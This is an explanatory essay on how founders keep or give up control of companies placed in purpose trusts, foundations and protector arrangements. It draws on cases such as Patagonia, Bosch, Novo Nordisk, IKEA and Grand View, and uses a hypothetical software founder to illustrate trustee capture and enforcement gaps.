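An enforcer may neglect the job or collude with the trustees to take the property. Morris notes that the settlor could appoint a second enforcer to supervise the first, but would then need a third to supervise the second. Low, another trusts scholar, asks why a settlor who knows someone more reliable than the trustee would not make that person the trustee instead.

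Low's question has a partial answer. An enforcer doesn't run the company or hold its shares, so can judge the trustees' decisions without having taken part in them. Charitable trusts also depend on an official, the attorney general, who may do nothing. But a private enforcer, unlike the attorney general, often owes the job to the founder.

Suppose Okell uses a Delaware purpose trust instead of her charitable one. Its aim is to keep Fenwater independent and its software safe and affordable for the towns. She keeps no power over the trustees. She names her former lawyer, Daniel Marsh, as enforcer, with the exclusive right to enforce the trust, and keeps the power to replace him.

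An enforcer in Delaware is a fiduciary by default, but Okell's instrument releases Marsh from fiduciary duty, as section 3556 permits. It also reduces the trustees' duties. Delaware allows this, but does not let a settlor excuse a fiduciary's wilful misconduct, which the Delaware Code defines narrowly as intentional wrongdoing that is malicious or designed to defraud or seek an unconscionable advantage.

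The trustees then elect directors who double the towns' fees and pay Okell a large bonus, and Marsh does nothing. By default, the towns could ask the Court of Chancery to replace Marsh if their interest in the trust's purpose went beyond the general public's, and as customers they would have a good argument that it did. But the instrument can remove that right as well, and section 3556 gives the attorney general no role in enforcement.

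If the trustees plan to dismiss Okell, Marsh could sue them, arguing that the company cannot stay independent without her. He may well lose, but the trustees might keep her to avoid the cost and delay of a lawsuit. Marsh cannot vote or choose a trustee, so Okell has less power through him than she had when she could replace the trustees herself, but she still largely decides when the trust's terms matter.

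A more independent enforcer would reduce this problem, but somebody must also fill the post when it falls vacant. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Delaware gave beneficiaries the power to fill vacant trust offices, including the enforcer's, when nobody can or will follow the procedure in the trust instrument. A trust without beneficiaries has nobody to use that power. The Court of Chancery can appoint an enforcer, but someone has to notice the vacancy and ask the court to act.

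### An aim that almost nothing breaches

Even an honest enforcer has to prove a breach. Suppose Okell gives the job to a respected water engineer whom she cannot remove, but writes the aim as "to preserve Fenwater's values and help communities flourish". The trustees agree to sell the company to a conglomerate that has raised prices everywhere else it operates. When the engineer sues, the trustees answer that the buyer will invest heavily in the software, which will help communities flourish.

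The engineer would probably lose. Morris Nichols explain that where an instrument does not limit a fiduciary's discretion, a Delaware court should interfere only if the fiduciary acted dishonestly or from an improper motive, so the trustees need only have believed their own argument. Okell's trust could therefore be valid in Delaware and still give the towns almost no protection. An English court would probably have held it void from the start, as in *Astor*. That would have defeated her plan, but it would at least have warned the towns that they had no protection.

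More precise terms would help. The instrument could forbid the trustees from approving a sale unless thirty of the forty towns agree, or from keeping directors who raise fees faster than inflation. An enforcer could prove a breach of either rule from public records. But rigid rules can become harmful or obsolete. A cap on fees might bankrupt Fenwater if its costs rose sharply, and in fifty years the towns may use some other technology. A sensible drafter would probably keep the broad aim, add a few firm prohibitions, and require the trustees to publish their reasons for major decisions.

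### Patagonia

The best-known recent transfer of this kind involved Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company that Yvon Chouinard founded in 1973. In 2022 Chouinard, his wife and their two adult children gave away the company, which was worth about $3 billion. They put all the voting shares, 2% of the total, into the Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the non-voting shares, the other 98%, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that works on climate change and conservation and can also spend money on politics.

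Patagonia pays Holdfast the profits it does not reinvest, which the company expected to be about $100 million a year. The trust holds the voting rights and approves board members and any change to the company's charter. Its stated aim is to protect Patagonia's purpose and values.

The Chouinard family stayed involved. Patagonia said when it announced the transfer that the family would guide the trust and elect and oversee its leadership. Family members would also stay on the company's board and guide Holdfast's giving.

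Critics mainly complained that a rich family had avoided a large tax bill, kept control of the company and gained a well-funded political organisation. Bloomberg estimated that selling the company could have cost the family more than $700 million in capital gains tax. Federal law also exempts gifts to organisations of Holdfast's type from gift tax.

Defenders reply that the Chouinards gave up an enormous fortune. They received no income tax deduction for the gift to Holdfast and paid about $17.5 million in tax on the gift of voting shares to the trust. Chouinard wrote that he had considered selling the company and giving away the proceeds, but could not be sure a new owner would keep its values or its workforce. He thought a stock market listing would put it under too much pressure to make short-term profits.

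Both sides have a point, because the family gave up the wealth but kept much of the control. The Chouinards cannot sell Patagonia for their own benefit or collect its dividends. But the people who choose the trust's leaders can easily influence how it votes, much as Okell could when she had the power to replace her trustees. How far the family could use that influence for its own ends depends on the duties in the trust instrument.

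The family also guides Holdfast, which would otherwise be the natural check because it owns 98% of the shares and loses money if the company is badly run. Patagonia's customers and employees therefore rely mainly on the Chouinards' sincerity, which nobody has given much reason to doubt, and on the successors the family picks.

### Stewardship trusts

In 2019 Oregon passed a statute allowing stewardship trusts, which hold a business for a purpose and can last indefinitely without beneficiaries. The statute requires a committee of at least three people to oversee the trust, as well as an enforcer, so a founder cannot leave all the control to one loyal trustee.

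The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0264* (2025), a bill for a similar "virtuous trust", would also bar a trustee from serving as an enforcer or sitting on the committee, which would make it harder for trustees to supervise themselves. But the committee and the enforcers could change or end the trust if they all agreed, so its permanence would depend on at least one of them refusing.

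## Foundations as owners that nobody owns

A foundation holds a company's shares itself, without the trustee that a purpose trust needs. *Shareholder Foundations (Holding Foundations) in Switzerland* lists Rolex, Lego, Carlsberg, Bosch and IKEA among the companies that foundations hold. Some of these foundations have outlived their founders by decades, so they are good evidence of what happens after a founder gives up control.

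### How a foundation works

In Liechtenstein, a founder can create a foundation without anyone else's agreement by signing a written declaration that states a purpose and dedicates at least 30,000 Swiss francs, dollars or euros to it. The founder also appoints the first foundation council, the board of at least two members that runs the foundation. Liechtenstein had 11,028 foundations at the end of 2019, according to *The Liechtenstein Foundation* (2022), a guide by the law firm Marxer & Partner.

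Shareholders can usually vote to wind up their company and divide what is left. A foundation has no shareholders, so nobody has that right. (American nonprofit corporations, such as the one that controls OpenAI, have no shareholders either.) Under Liechtenstein's foundation law, the council may dissolve the foundation only on certain grounds, for example if it has achieved its purpose or no longer can. If the council decides to dissolve it without such grounds, a court can annul the decision.

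The council can change the foundation's purpose only if that purpose has become unattainable, unlawful or irrational, or if circumstances have changed so much that the foundation no longer serves what the founder wanted. The foundation's deed must also give the council the power to make the change. If the deed does not, someone has to ask a court.

A foundation has a practical advantage over a purpose trust because the shares stay in the foundation's name when a council member leaves. When a trustee dies or resigns, the shares may have to go into a successor's name. However, Marxer & Partner note that a foundation's beneficiaries, unlike those of a trust, cannot trace its property into other people's hands.

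A foundation's council still needs oversight. In Liechtenstein, a state authority supervises foundations that serve the public benefit and any others whose deeds provide for it. The authority reviews a yearly audit report and can inspect the books, but it must ask a court to dismiss council members or cancel their decisions.

A foundation that serves a family or a company usually falls outside this system. Its founder, beneficiaries and members of its governing bodies can go to court, and a judge can act without being asked in urgent cases, such as a suspected crime. But if the foundation exists only to preserve a company, it may have no beneficiary with a reason to complain. That leaves mainly the founder and insiders to enforce the purpose, much as in a purpose trust whose enforcer is the founder's friend.

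### What the founder can keep

A Liechtenstein foundation is generally irrevocable once it exists. Marxer & Partner call this the principle of "petrification", because the founder's intention is fixed from then on. But the founder can reserve a right in the deed to revoke or amend the foundation. A founder who revokes it receives the remaining property by default, and one who amends it can choose new beneficiaries, including himself or herself. Founders cannot sell these rights or leave them to heirs, and a company that sets up a foundation cannot reserve them.

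Suppose Okell had put Fenwater's voting shares into a Liechtenstein foundation and reserved the right to amend it. She could, without anyone's consent, rewrite its purpose, make herself a beneficiary and change how it chooses its council.

The courts recognise that such a founder has not fully given the property away. In Liechtenstein, a child with a right to part of a parent's estate normally has no claim on property that the parent gave to a foundation more than two years before dying. But if the parent kept the right to revoke the gift, the two years start only when the parent dies or gives up the right to revoke. Marxer & Partner think that creditors may be able to seize a reserved right and use it, as the receivers did with Demirel's power to revoke his trusts.

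A founder without reserved rights can still sit on the council or chair it. Founders also sign "mandate agreements", in which council members promise to follow the founder's instructions. The members' duties to the foundation override these agreements, so members can refuse an instruction that conflicts with the foundation's deed. Within those limits, the founder can tell them how to use their discretion.

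Under article 86 of the Swiss Civil Code (1907), a public authority can change a foundation's purpose if the original purpose has changed so much in significance or effect that the foundation plainly no longer matches the founder's intentions. The supervisory authority or the foundation's board must request the change.

Article 86a of the Swiss Civil Code lets a founder obtain a change without showing any of this, but only if the charter reserves the right and at least ten years have passed since the foundation began or since the founder's last request. The authority must then make the change, but a charitable foundation must stay charitable. The founder can use the right in a will but cannot pass it to heirs. A company that set up a foundation loses the right after 20 years at the latest. EFC (2011), a country profile, notes that Swiss founders have no other specific rights.

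Since January 2024, article 86a has also covered the foundation's organisation. A founder could presumably use it to change how the foundation chooses its board, which may matter more for control than the purpose does. But the ten-year wait makes it of little use in a dispute. If a Swiss board planned to dismiss Okell next month, article 86a would help her only if she had reserved the right and already waited ten years.

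Denmark relies more on disclosure and public supervision. According to Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024), a Danish foundation's statutes must state any special rights held by the founder or third parties, and the Danish Business Authority reviews the registration of foundations that own businesses. HjulmandKaptain's *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*, a law firm's summary of the country's governance recommendations, says the board's only duty is to serve the foundation's interests. Copenhagen Business School's *FAQ* compares Danish foundations to irrevocable trusts.

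### Bosch

Robert Bosch founded the German engineering company Bosch in 1886 and died in 1942. According to Stewards, a group that promotes this kind of ownership, his will described three possible structures for the company and his executors chose one. The present arrangement dates from 1964 (Bosch, 2017).

Bosch separates the money from the votes. About 94% of the capital belongs to Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity that is legally a limited company, although *Stiftung* means "foundation" in German. The charity receives dividends but has transferred its votes to a partnership called Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, which holds most of the votes and almost none of the capital. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains the split as a way to keep charitable work apart from business. The Bosch family has kept 0.001% of the shares, which carry about 7% of the votes.

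This removes some temptations. The charity cannot vote for higher dividends, and the partners who vote do not receive them. But it also leaves the company's largest investor unable to replace bad directors.

The partners appear to choose their own successors, some of whom come from the company's management. According to Automotive World, Tilman Todenhöfer joined Bosch's management board in 1993 and the partnership in 1996. He became one of the partnership's two managing partners in 2003 and joined the supervisory board, which oversees management, in 2004. Bosch sets an age limit for partners, so they cannot stay for life.

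The arrangement has lasted for six decades, but it has never been tested by a founder who changed his mind, because Robert Bosch had been dead for 22 years when it took effect.

### Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls 77% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, through an investment company called Novo Holdings. The foundation's board chooses most of its own members, and employees elect the others. The founders of the business died decades ago. Danish authorities supervise the foundation, partly to ensure that its board manages it responsibly.

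Novo Nordisk's share price began to fall in mid-2024. Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* reports that the foundation asked in 2025 for more seats on the company's board and a faster change of chief executive. The chief executive was soon leaving. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had run the company from 2000 to 2016, joined the company's board as an observer.

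That October, the two boards disagreed about how many directors to replace. According to the company board's account in Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), the directors wanted to add a few new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a more extensive change. The directors decided to call a shareholders' meeting, partly because the foundation had most of the votes. At the meeting on 14 November, seven directors stepped down, including the chair and vice chair, and shareholders elected Sørensen as chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

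A foundation can therefore act as forcefully as any other controlling shareholder. The other shareholders could not have outvoted it, and they cannot dismiss its board. Public supervisors are there to enforce the law and the foundation's statutes, not to correct poor business judgment. The shake-up may have been what the company needed, but nobody outside the foundation could have stopped it if it was a mistake.

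Sørensen told investors that he would stay for two or three years and that the foundation did not want to govern this way in the long term, according to BioSpace. He handed the chair of Novo Holdings to Lars Green, but Green sits on the foundation's board too. The foundation holds 77% of the votes, so it will decide when its close involvement ends.

### IKEA

Ingvar Kamprad founded IKEA in Sweden in 1943. In the 1980s he split the company into three groups. A Dutch foundation, Stichting INGKA, received the group that now runs most of the stores. The Kamprad family kept a smaller group called Ikano. The third group, Inter IKEA, owns the IKEA concept and licenses it to the stores for 3% of their sales. In 1989 Kamprad placed Inter IKEA under the Interogo Foundation in Liechtenstein.

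For years, Kamprad said that he and his family no longer controlled IKEA, and observers thought that the Dutch foundation owned it. In January 2011, a Swedish television documentary revealed Interogo's role and estimated that it was worth about 100 billion kronor (The Local, 2011). In a statement before the broadcast, quoted in ScandAsia's *Ikea Skirts Taxes With 'Secret' Foundation*, Kamprad said that Interogo was "controlled by my family", although its board consisted entirely of outsiders.

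Smålandsposten's *Two people in total control*, a Swedish newspaper report on Interogo's statutes, suggests how both could be true. Interogo's board then had two members, who held formal power over the group, but a body in Canada called Appo Trust could replace them. The newspaper said that the family controlled Appo Trust, but did not give its evidence. If that is right, the Kamprads had the same power as Okell in her original arrangement.

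*Foundation Ownership at IKEA* (Thomsen and Theisen, 2018) describes stricter rules. The charter makes Kamprad's gift to Interogo irrevocable and bars him and his descendants from ever receiving donations from the foundation. A three-member council runs Interogo, and no family member may sit on it. A seven-member advisory council appoints and dismisses the council's members. The family is entitled to a minority of seats on the advisory council and held one in 2021. When a non-family member leaves the advisory council, they nominate a successor and the advisory council votes.

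The charter that Thomsen and Theisen cite dates from 2013, two years after the broadcast, so the family may have had stronger rights when Kamprad made his admission. Interogo's council can change most of the charter but not the purpose.

Kamprad also had influence beyond what the rules gave him. Thomsen and Theisen write that he made, or at least influenced, most of Interogo's decisions until he retired in 2013, with help from trusted employees, most of whom had worked at IKEA for decades. He could not take the property back during those 24 years, but he had little need to while he had so much influence over it. He died in 2018, and the advisory council's members now largely choose who joins them.

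Interogo's statutes also barred it from giving information to outsiders unless its board unanimously agreed, and Liechtenstein law lets a founder stay anonymous. For more than 20 years, this secrecy kept IKEA's employees and suppliers from finding out who appointed the people in charge. Interogo now publishes the names of its council members.

### Whether foundation-owned companies last longer

The main evidence that foundations need not be poor owners comes from Denmark, where many large companies belong to them. Economists long expected foundations to be poor owners because a self-perpetuating board has no personal stake in the profits and answers to no shareholders, so it has little reason to push managers to perform.

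Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) compared foundation-owned companies with those owned by individuals or dispersed shareholders, using the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. To his surprise, the foundation-owned companies performed slightly better. Later studies of profits, growth and share returns have found that, on average, foundation-owned companies do as well as other companies or slightly better.

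Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, found that foundation-owned companies in Denmark change owners and managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than companies with other kinds of owner. The foundation-owned companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

Selection probably explains part of the difference in survival. Founders are unlikely to put a failing company into a foundation. It also takes time to build a company worth preserving, so many of these companies had already survived their riskiest years before the transfer. Unless researchers compare them with companies that were equally old and healthy at that point, they will attribute the effects of the founder's earlier success to the foundation.

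Judging companies by how long they survive also favors those owned by foundations. Many ordinary companies disappear because someone buys them, sometimes at an excellent price. A foundation that exists to keep a company independent will normally refuse to sell, so the company can last longer without being better managed.

The low borrowing is harder to interpret. Less debt makes bankruptcy less likely, and a foundation may well encourage caution, but cautious founders may also be more likely to choose foundations. Kamprad told his employees in 2012 that he had decided in the 1980s never to list IKEA on the stock market, and that he did not want it at the mercy of banks. It would be hard to separate the effect of his foundations from that of his own caution.

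The performance findings are stronger evidence that having no owner does not severely damage a company than that foundation ownership helps it. Selection would have to be very strong to hide severe damage in study after study, but it could easily produce a small advantage by itself. A better test would follow companies before and after the transfer and compare them with similar companies whose founders kept them.

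Some of the money for this research comes from the foundations themselves. Thomsen holds a professorship named after the Novo Nordisk Foundation, and Interogo contributes to the research project that supported the later work on the IKEA study. This makes independent replication more valuable, though it is no reason to reject the results.

### A foundation that lasts and a founder who has let go

These findings don't measure whether the founders gave up control. The same foundation owned Inter IKEA every year from 1989 to 2013, which counts as stable foundation ownership by the usual measures, but Kamprad was still influencing most of its decisions. A founder could also give up control completely, by giving a company to a foundation, keeping no rights and never speaking to the council again, and the company could still go bankrupt five years later.

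The founders of Bosch and Novo Nordisk kept control until they died, while IKEA's founder seems to have largely lost it when he retired. Reserved rights in Liechtenstein and Switzerland also end when a founder dies, so the control they give is temporary. This doesn't protect the people who depend on the company while the founder is alive, and afterward they depend on whoever has learned to run the foundation in the meantime.

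Suppose Okell gives her voting shares to a Danish foundation, keeps no special rights and takes one of the three seats on its board. Two colleagues who have worked for her for twenty years take the other two. The transfer is genuine, and Fenwater may well outlast its rivals. But she can still double the towns' fees if just one of those colleagues agrees.

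## Protectors and other offices that keep a settlor's influence

Okell could keep influence over Fenwater without a seat on any board by setting up a trust and becoming its protector, who has powers over the trust but is not a trustee. She could also ask a friend to take the office. Two Privy Council judges, Briggs and Richards (2026), explain in *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* that the title "protector" has no settled legal meaning. The law imposes duties on trustees but has not yet attached any to that title, so a protector's powers and duties depend almost entirely on the trust instrument.

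Protectors became common in offshore trusts in the mid to late 1980s. A family that moves its trust to Bermuda usually has to use a local trust company that knows little about the family, and wants someone closer to home to watch that company. The family trusts in the 2026 case, known as the X Trusts, followed this pattern. Bermudian companies replaced many of the English trustees in 1989 and 1990, and by 1991 the family was considering protectors. In a 2013 passage quoted by Briggs and Richards, a Bermudian judge said more frankly that a friend or adviser serving as protector can respond to the settlor's wishes "without acting formally on his behalf".

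### The usual powers

Most protectors can veto some of the trustees' decisions. A veto over payments lets the protector stop money from reaching a beneficiary but not send it anywhere else. A veto over the trustees' votes is more useful to a founder. The trustees of the X Trusts need the protectors' written consent before they sell or vote their shares in the family's main company. Such a veto favours whoever already runs the company, because directors of a Delaware company stay in office until shareholders elect their successors. If Okell could veto the votes of Fenwater's trustees, she could keep a friendly board in place and so keep her job.

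The power to replace trustees gives more control, since its holder can influence every decision the trustees make. It can also change a trust's tax position. Mishcon de Reya's *A blessing and a curse* (2026) describes a 2026 Guernsey case in which the court approved a protector's decision to replace the trustee with one based in the United Kingdom, which would bring the trusts within British tax. Some instruments restrict the power. The protectors of the X Trusts can replace trustees only in an emergency, but they decide what counts as one.

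A protector who can change the trust's governing law can alter the rules for everyone involved, despite having no say in daily decisions. The protector might choose a jurisdiction that places fewer duties on protectors, or an offshore centre whose statutes protect a settlor's reserved powers.

Someone with the power to add or exclude beneficiaries decides whom the trust serves, and this power can amount to ownership if the holders may add themselves. Charitable and purpose trusts have no beneficiaries to add or exclude, so the equivalent is a power to change the trust's purpose.

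A protector who must approve amendments can block changes to the trust's terms but cannot write new ones. This veto does more to make the terms permanent than any other common protector power, as long as the protector is independent of the settlor. If the protector is the settlor's ally, the two of them need only persuade the trustees to agree to an amendment.

Each protector of the X Trusts can appoint a successor, so a settlor's influence could pass from one like-minded protector to the next. While the office is vacant, the trustees can act without a protector's consent. A trust on the Isle of Man had no clause on succession and could not function without a protector, so the court there held that it had the power to appoint one.

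### Whose interests a protector must serve

Whether a protector must put the trust's ends first depends on whether the power is fiduciary or personal. Courts decide this by reading the trust instrument and, if it doesn't specify, by looking at what the power is for and who holds it. In the Isle of Man case, the trustees needed the protector's consent to several crucial decisions, and one judge concluded that the protector had to consider those decisions from the beneficiaries' point of view. Pugachev's powers were found to be personal, largely because he was a settlor who could also benefit. In Jersey, according to Mondaq's *Changes Of Trustees And Protectors In Contentious Circumstances In Jersey*, it is well established that the power to change a trustee or protector is fiduciary.

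A settlor can also state in the trust deed that the protector owes no fiduciary duty to anyone, as in the 2013 Bermudian case. The protector in that case, who was also the main beneficiary, refused to let another beneficiary see the trust's accounts. The court held that he still had to use this power in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries, because beneficiaries who cannot get information cannot enforce their rights. The ruling probably does not limit every personal power in this way, since the court was protecting a right that beneficiaries already had.

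A fiduciary protector is under stricter limits. Briggs and Richards explain that the protector may not profit from the office, must not let a conflict of interest affect decisions, and must use each power for its proper purpose. The protector owes loyalty to the beneficiaries, not the settlor. In 2012, beneficiaries of two Jersey trusts asked the court to remove a protector, and the judge attributed the problem to his "misconceived view of himself as the living guardian and enforcer of the settlor's wishes".

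### What a protector with a veto may consider

These duties do not settle what a protector should consider before using a veto. In 2017 the trustees of the X Trusts proposed to divide property worth billions of pounds between two branches of the family, starting from a split of two-thirds to one-third. The protectors, two Jersey companies, thought this unfair and feared that the shares in the main company would lose value if the branches stopped voting together. The trustees asked the Bermudian courts whether the protectors could veto the proposal for these reasons.

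The branch in line for the larger share argued that they could not. It said a protector has what lawyers call the narrow role, which is only to check that the trustees have acted lawfully, and must consent to any plan that reasonable and properly informed trustees could adopt. The other branch argued for the wider role, in which a protector can veto a lawful plan because it is a bad one.

The Bermudian courts chose the narrow role in 2021 and again in 2023. They reasoned that the settlors had appointed the trustees to run the trusts, and that a protector with a free choice would be the real decision-maker instead of overseeing the trustees. They also expected the wider role to cause duplicated work and deadlock.

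Jersey's Royal Court reached the opposite conclusion in the *Piedmont* case, also in 2021. Sir Michael Birt pointed out that settlors tend to appoint trusted friends and advisers, which makes little sense if the protector's job is only to check legality, since a court can do that anyway. He gave the example of trustees who decide to pay a large sum to a young grandchild. The decision may be rational, but many settlors would want a protector to stop it. Birt added that a protector must not insist on one preferred plan, and should often consent to a decision that he or she would not have made.

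In March 2026 the Privy Council unanimously overturned the Bermudian rulings. Briggs and Richards thought the lower courts had asked the wrong question. If an instrument gives someone a veto without specifying how to use it, the holder is free to decide, subject to any limits in the rest of the instrument and the general law. They compared the holder to a landlord whose consent a tenant needs to sublet. The landlord need not be reasonable unless the lease or a statute requires it.

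Other clauses in the X Trusts supported this reading. The protectors could give up their powers permanently, which would be odd if their duty was to catch illegality. If joint protectors disagreed, the trustees could go ahead after hearing them, even if one protector thought the plan unlawful. The judges said the settlors had deliberately built the possibility of deadlock into the structure.

Mishcon de Reya consider the debate "largely settled", which seems right for fiduciary protectors under standard wording. Cayman Compass' *Privy Council ruling has major implications for Cayman's trusts* (2026) predicts that the ruling will affect other offshore centres, including Cayman, where the Privy Council is the final court of appeal. But the ruling is about how to interpret a trust instrument that doesn't specify the protector's role, so a settlor can still choose the narrow role by stating it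 in the instrument. The ruling also doesn't cover protectors whose powers are personal.

The judges also did not say who breaks a deadlock, and Birt had left open whether a court could. In a 2024 Jersey case, the court approved a division of family assets after the protector had refused to consent to it. Collas Crill's *In The Representation Of Summit Services* (2024) reports that the court urged the protector to reconsider but did not override the refusal.

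The ruling makes a protector a more useful check on trustees, but also harder to challenge. In the narrow role, a protector who wanted to please the settlor by blocking the trustees' plan would have had to find something unlawful in it. In the wider role, a plausible objection on the merits is enough, and a court will seldom be able to tell whether it was the real reason. The judges drew a fine line between serving the settlor's interests, which a protector may not do, and guarding "the beneficiaries and the settlor" against decisions that stray too far from the family's expectations, which a protector may do.

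### Grand View and the purpose of a power

Protectors and trustees must use fiduciary powers for their proper purpose. Richards (2022), in *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong*, applied this rule to a power that looked unlimited.

The brothers YC Wang and YT Wang built Formosa Plastics Group into one of Taiwan's largest conglomerates. They had two Bermudian trusts created on the same day in May 2001. The Wang Family Trust, despite its name, was a purpose trust that supported the group's growth and charitable aims, and no relative could benefit from it. The Global Resource Trust was for the brothers' children and later descendants, and soon held shares in the group worth about $90 million.

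The trustee of the descendants' trust could add "any person" to those it might pay, or exclude anyone, and the deed described its discretion as "absolute and unfettered". By 2005 the brothers had decided to keep large personal shareholdings, which their children would inherit, and concluded that the children no longer needed a trust as well. The trustee's directors agreed. Without asking a court for approval, they added the trustee of the purpose trust as a recipient, excluded the entire family and transferred all the assets to the purpose trust. YC Wang's eldest son sued in 2018, and by the time the case reached Bermuda's Court of Appeal the shares were worth about $560 million.

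The Privy Council held the transfer void, even on the directors' own account. Richards accepted that the wording of the power covered what they had done. But a fiduciary who acts in good faith and within the words of a power can still misuse it if the settlor gave it for another purpose. A court works out that purpose from the instrument and the circumstances in which the settlor made it. The deed named only the brothers' descendants as beneficiaries, and the brothers had put a much larger sum into a separate trust for their public aims. Richards concluded that the power existed to further the interests of one or more of the family beneficiaries, for instance by adding a spouse or stepchild, and did not allow the trustee to exclude all of them.

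The rule therefore stops settlors who change their minds from redirecting a trust through compliant trustees. It stopped the brothers here, even though they wanted nothing for themselves and were trying to give more away, because their wishes in 2005 could not change the purpose the power had in 2001.

The family's lawyers argued that no power can ever be used to destroy a trust's basic character, but Richards rejected that as an absolute rule. A settlor can probably give trustees the power to replace all the beneficiaries by making this clear at the outset. Trustees may also consider the settlor's later wishes when they choose among existing beneficiaries.

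Someone also has to sue, and more than twelve years passed before a member of the Wang family did, even though he had a fortune to recover. If Fenwater's trustees misused a power to transfer its shares, the towns would depend on the attorney general choosing to sue.

### Letters of wishes and family trustee companies

Settlors often write the trustees a letter of wishes, which is usually confidential, explaining how they would like the trustees to use their discretion. The judge in the 2012 Jersey case said that trustees must have due regard to such a letter but need not follow it. A protector can only try to ensure that they consider it. Under *Grand View*, a letter can help a court identify the purpose of a power only if it was written at about the same time as the trust.

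A letter gives the settlor no power by itself. Its influence depends on what the trustees think will happen if they ignore it. If Okell can dismiss the trustees, a polite letter about how much she values her job as chief executive will read like an instruction to keep her in it.

The Wang brothers could talk to the trustees' directors, so they did not need a letter of wishes. Each trustee was a private trust company, which a family forms to act as trustee of its own trusts. The two companies had the same five directors: two daughters of one brother, two sons of the other, and a colleague who had worked for the group for many years. A settlor has less need of a protector to explain the family and its business to a distant trustee when the directors already know both, but such directors are also less likely to resist the settlor.

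A settlor can also use a private trust company to get around a clause that protects trustees from dismissal. Suppose Fenwater's trustee is a company whose shares Okell owns, and the trust instrument forbids her to remove it. She can replace all its directors without breaking that clause, because the same company is still the trustee. Anyone checking a settlor's powers should therefore find out who owns the trustee.

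### Directed trusts

American settlors can go further than a veto by creating a directed trust, in which someone who is not a trustee, often called a trust director, can tell the trustee what to do. Morley and Sitkoff (2018), in *Making Directed Trusts Work*, describe the Uniform Directed Trust Act, a 2017 model law that they helped to draft. Under the act, the director owes the same duties as a trustee in a similar position, and the trustee who carries out the directions is liable only for wilful misconduct. Vermont and Utah are among the states that have enacted it.

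This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but the act does not cover a power to appoint or remove a trustee or director, which is a large gap for anyone worried about control. Whether that power carries any duties depends on the rest of the state's law, which is often uncertain.

Delaware has its own statute, which lets the settlor decide what duties a trust director owes. Greenleaf Trust's *Directed Trusts Welcome to the Situs Wars* (2026) observes that in a Delaware trust, apparently neither the trustee nor the director has to owe the beneficiaries fiduciary duties. Okell could put Fenwater's shares into a directed purpose trust there, name herself trust director with sole power over the votes, and release herself from fiduciary duty. She could not revoke the trust, but she would choose the board as freely as before.

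### A way back or the only check

A protector or director can hand control back to a founder who has formally given it up. The office is attractive for this purpose because it looks like a safeguard, and outsiders who learn that a trust has a protector may assume the protector is there to protect them.

But removing the office can leave nobody able to stop a bad decision. If Fenwater's trustees honestly believed that selling to the conglomerate with a record of raising prices would help the towns, the attorney general might have no case against them. A protector in the wider role could refuse consent. Yet the same protector could block a good sale that would rescue Fenwater from bankruptcy. The protector could also give up the veto if the instrument allows it, as the protectors of the X Trusts can.

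The founder can avoid much of this conflict by choosing the powers carefully. Someone who controls the votes or can dismiss trustees at will can run the company, but someone who can only veto a sale or an amendment can do no more than keep the arrangement in place. A founder who wants to give up control could give a protector the vetoes, allow the removal of trustees only for misconduct, and leave the votes entirely to the trustees. Someone could still gain by abusing these powers, so it matters who holds them.

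Okell knows better than anyone what the trust is for, but she also has a personal interest in her job and her 3 million shares. If her powers are fiduciary, she is not allowed to use them to protect either interest, but someone would have to discover and prove that she had done so.

A friend has less to gain. But friends are loyal, and like the protector in the 2012 case, they may honestly believe it is their duty to carry out the settlor's wishes. Okell could mention over dinner that she was worried about the trustees, instead of giving an instruction that could later appear in court.

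An independent professional has a reputation to lose and can be liable for careless work. In *Piedmont*, the first protector was the father of the family, who could also appoint and remove the trustees. He fell out with his daughter, and the family spent years in court. According to WTLR's *Re Piedmont Trust and Riviera Trust* (2022), a company called Rysaffe took over as protector in 2019. It acted as a protector should, rejecting the trustees' first proposal for dividing the assets and consenting to a revised one in 2021. Still, professionals depend on fees, so one whom Okell can replace has a reason to please her.

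A public official would owe Okell nothing, and the towns' residents would have some influence over the official through elections. The law already gives officials a small part in charitable directed trusts. Utah law, for example, applies the rules on notifying the attorney general of a charitable interest to trust directors as well as trustees. Holding a full veto would be a much larger job, and an official might lack the time or expertise for it. An elected official might also block a sale to win votes, or approve it to please a donor.

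For the towns, the best choice may be a professional whom the attorney general appoints and can replace, with fees fixed in the trust instrument. Okell could still write to that person about her worries, just as anyone in the forty towns could.

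## Trustee capture

Trustee capture occurs when trustees who are formally free to decide in fact follow the settlor, the company or another interested party. A trust instrument can bar Okell from dismissing Fenwater's trustees or vetoing their votes, but it cannot stop them from following her lead, which they may do without any threat or instruction. If Okell chose the trustees, tells them most of what they know about the water business and sees them socially, they may vote her way for years while believing that they are using their own judgment.

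Capture can develop long after everyone signed the deed in good faith, as trustees drift into following the founder. In a sham, by contrast, the parties never intend to honour the deed. Capture can also occur without a breach of duty. Trustees must make up their own minds, so a trustee who votes as Okell asks without considering the question is in breach. But a trustee who considers the question and agrees with Okell because he has heard from nobody else is probably not in breach.

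Honest agreement is hard to tell apart from capture because the trustees vote the same way in both cases. The difference is what they would have done if Okell had wanted the opposite, which nobody can observe. Outsiders can look for indirect evidence, such as whether the trustees have ever refused her something important and whether they take advice from people she did not choose. A long record without conflict proves little, because Okell may have learned what the trustees would reject and stopped asking for it, in which case they are doing their job.

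### How trustees come to follow someone else

The founder usually chooses the first trustees. Okell would naturally pick people who share her view of Fenwater, so she would not need to pressure them later to do what she wants.

The power to renew trustees' terms matters as much as the power to remove trustees. If trustees serve one-year terms and Okell decides who gets another, she can get rid of any of them within a year without dismissing anyone. A reader who checks the trust instrument only for a power of removal would miss this.

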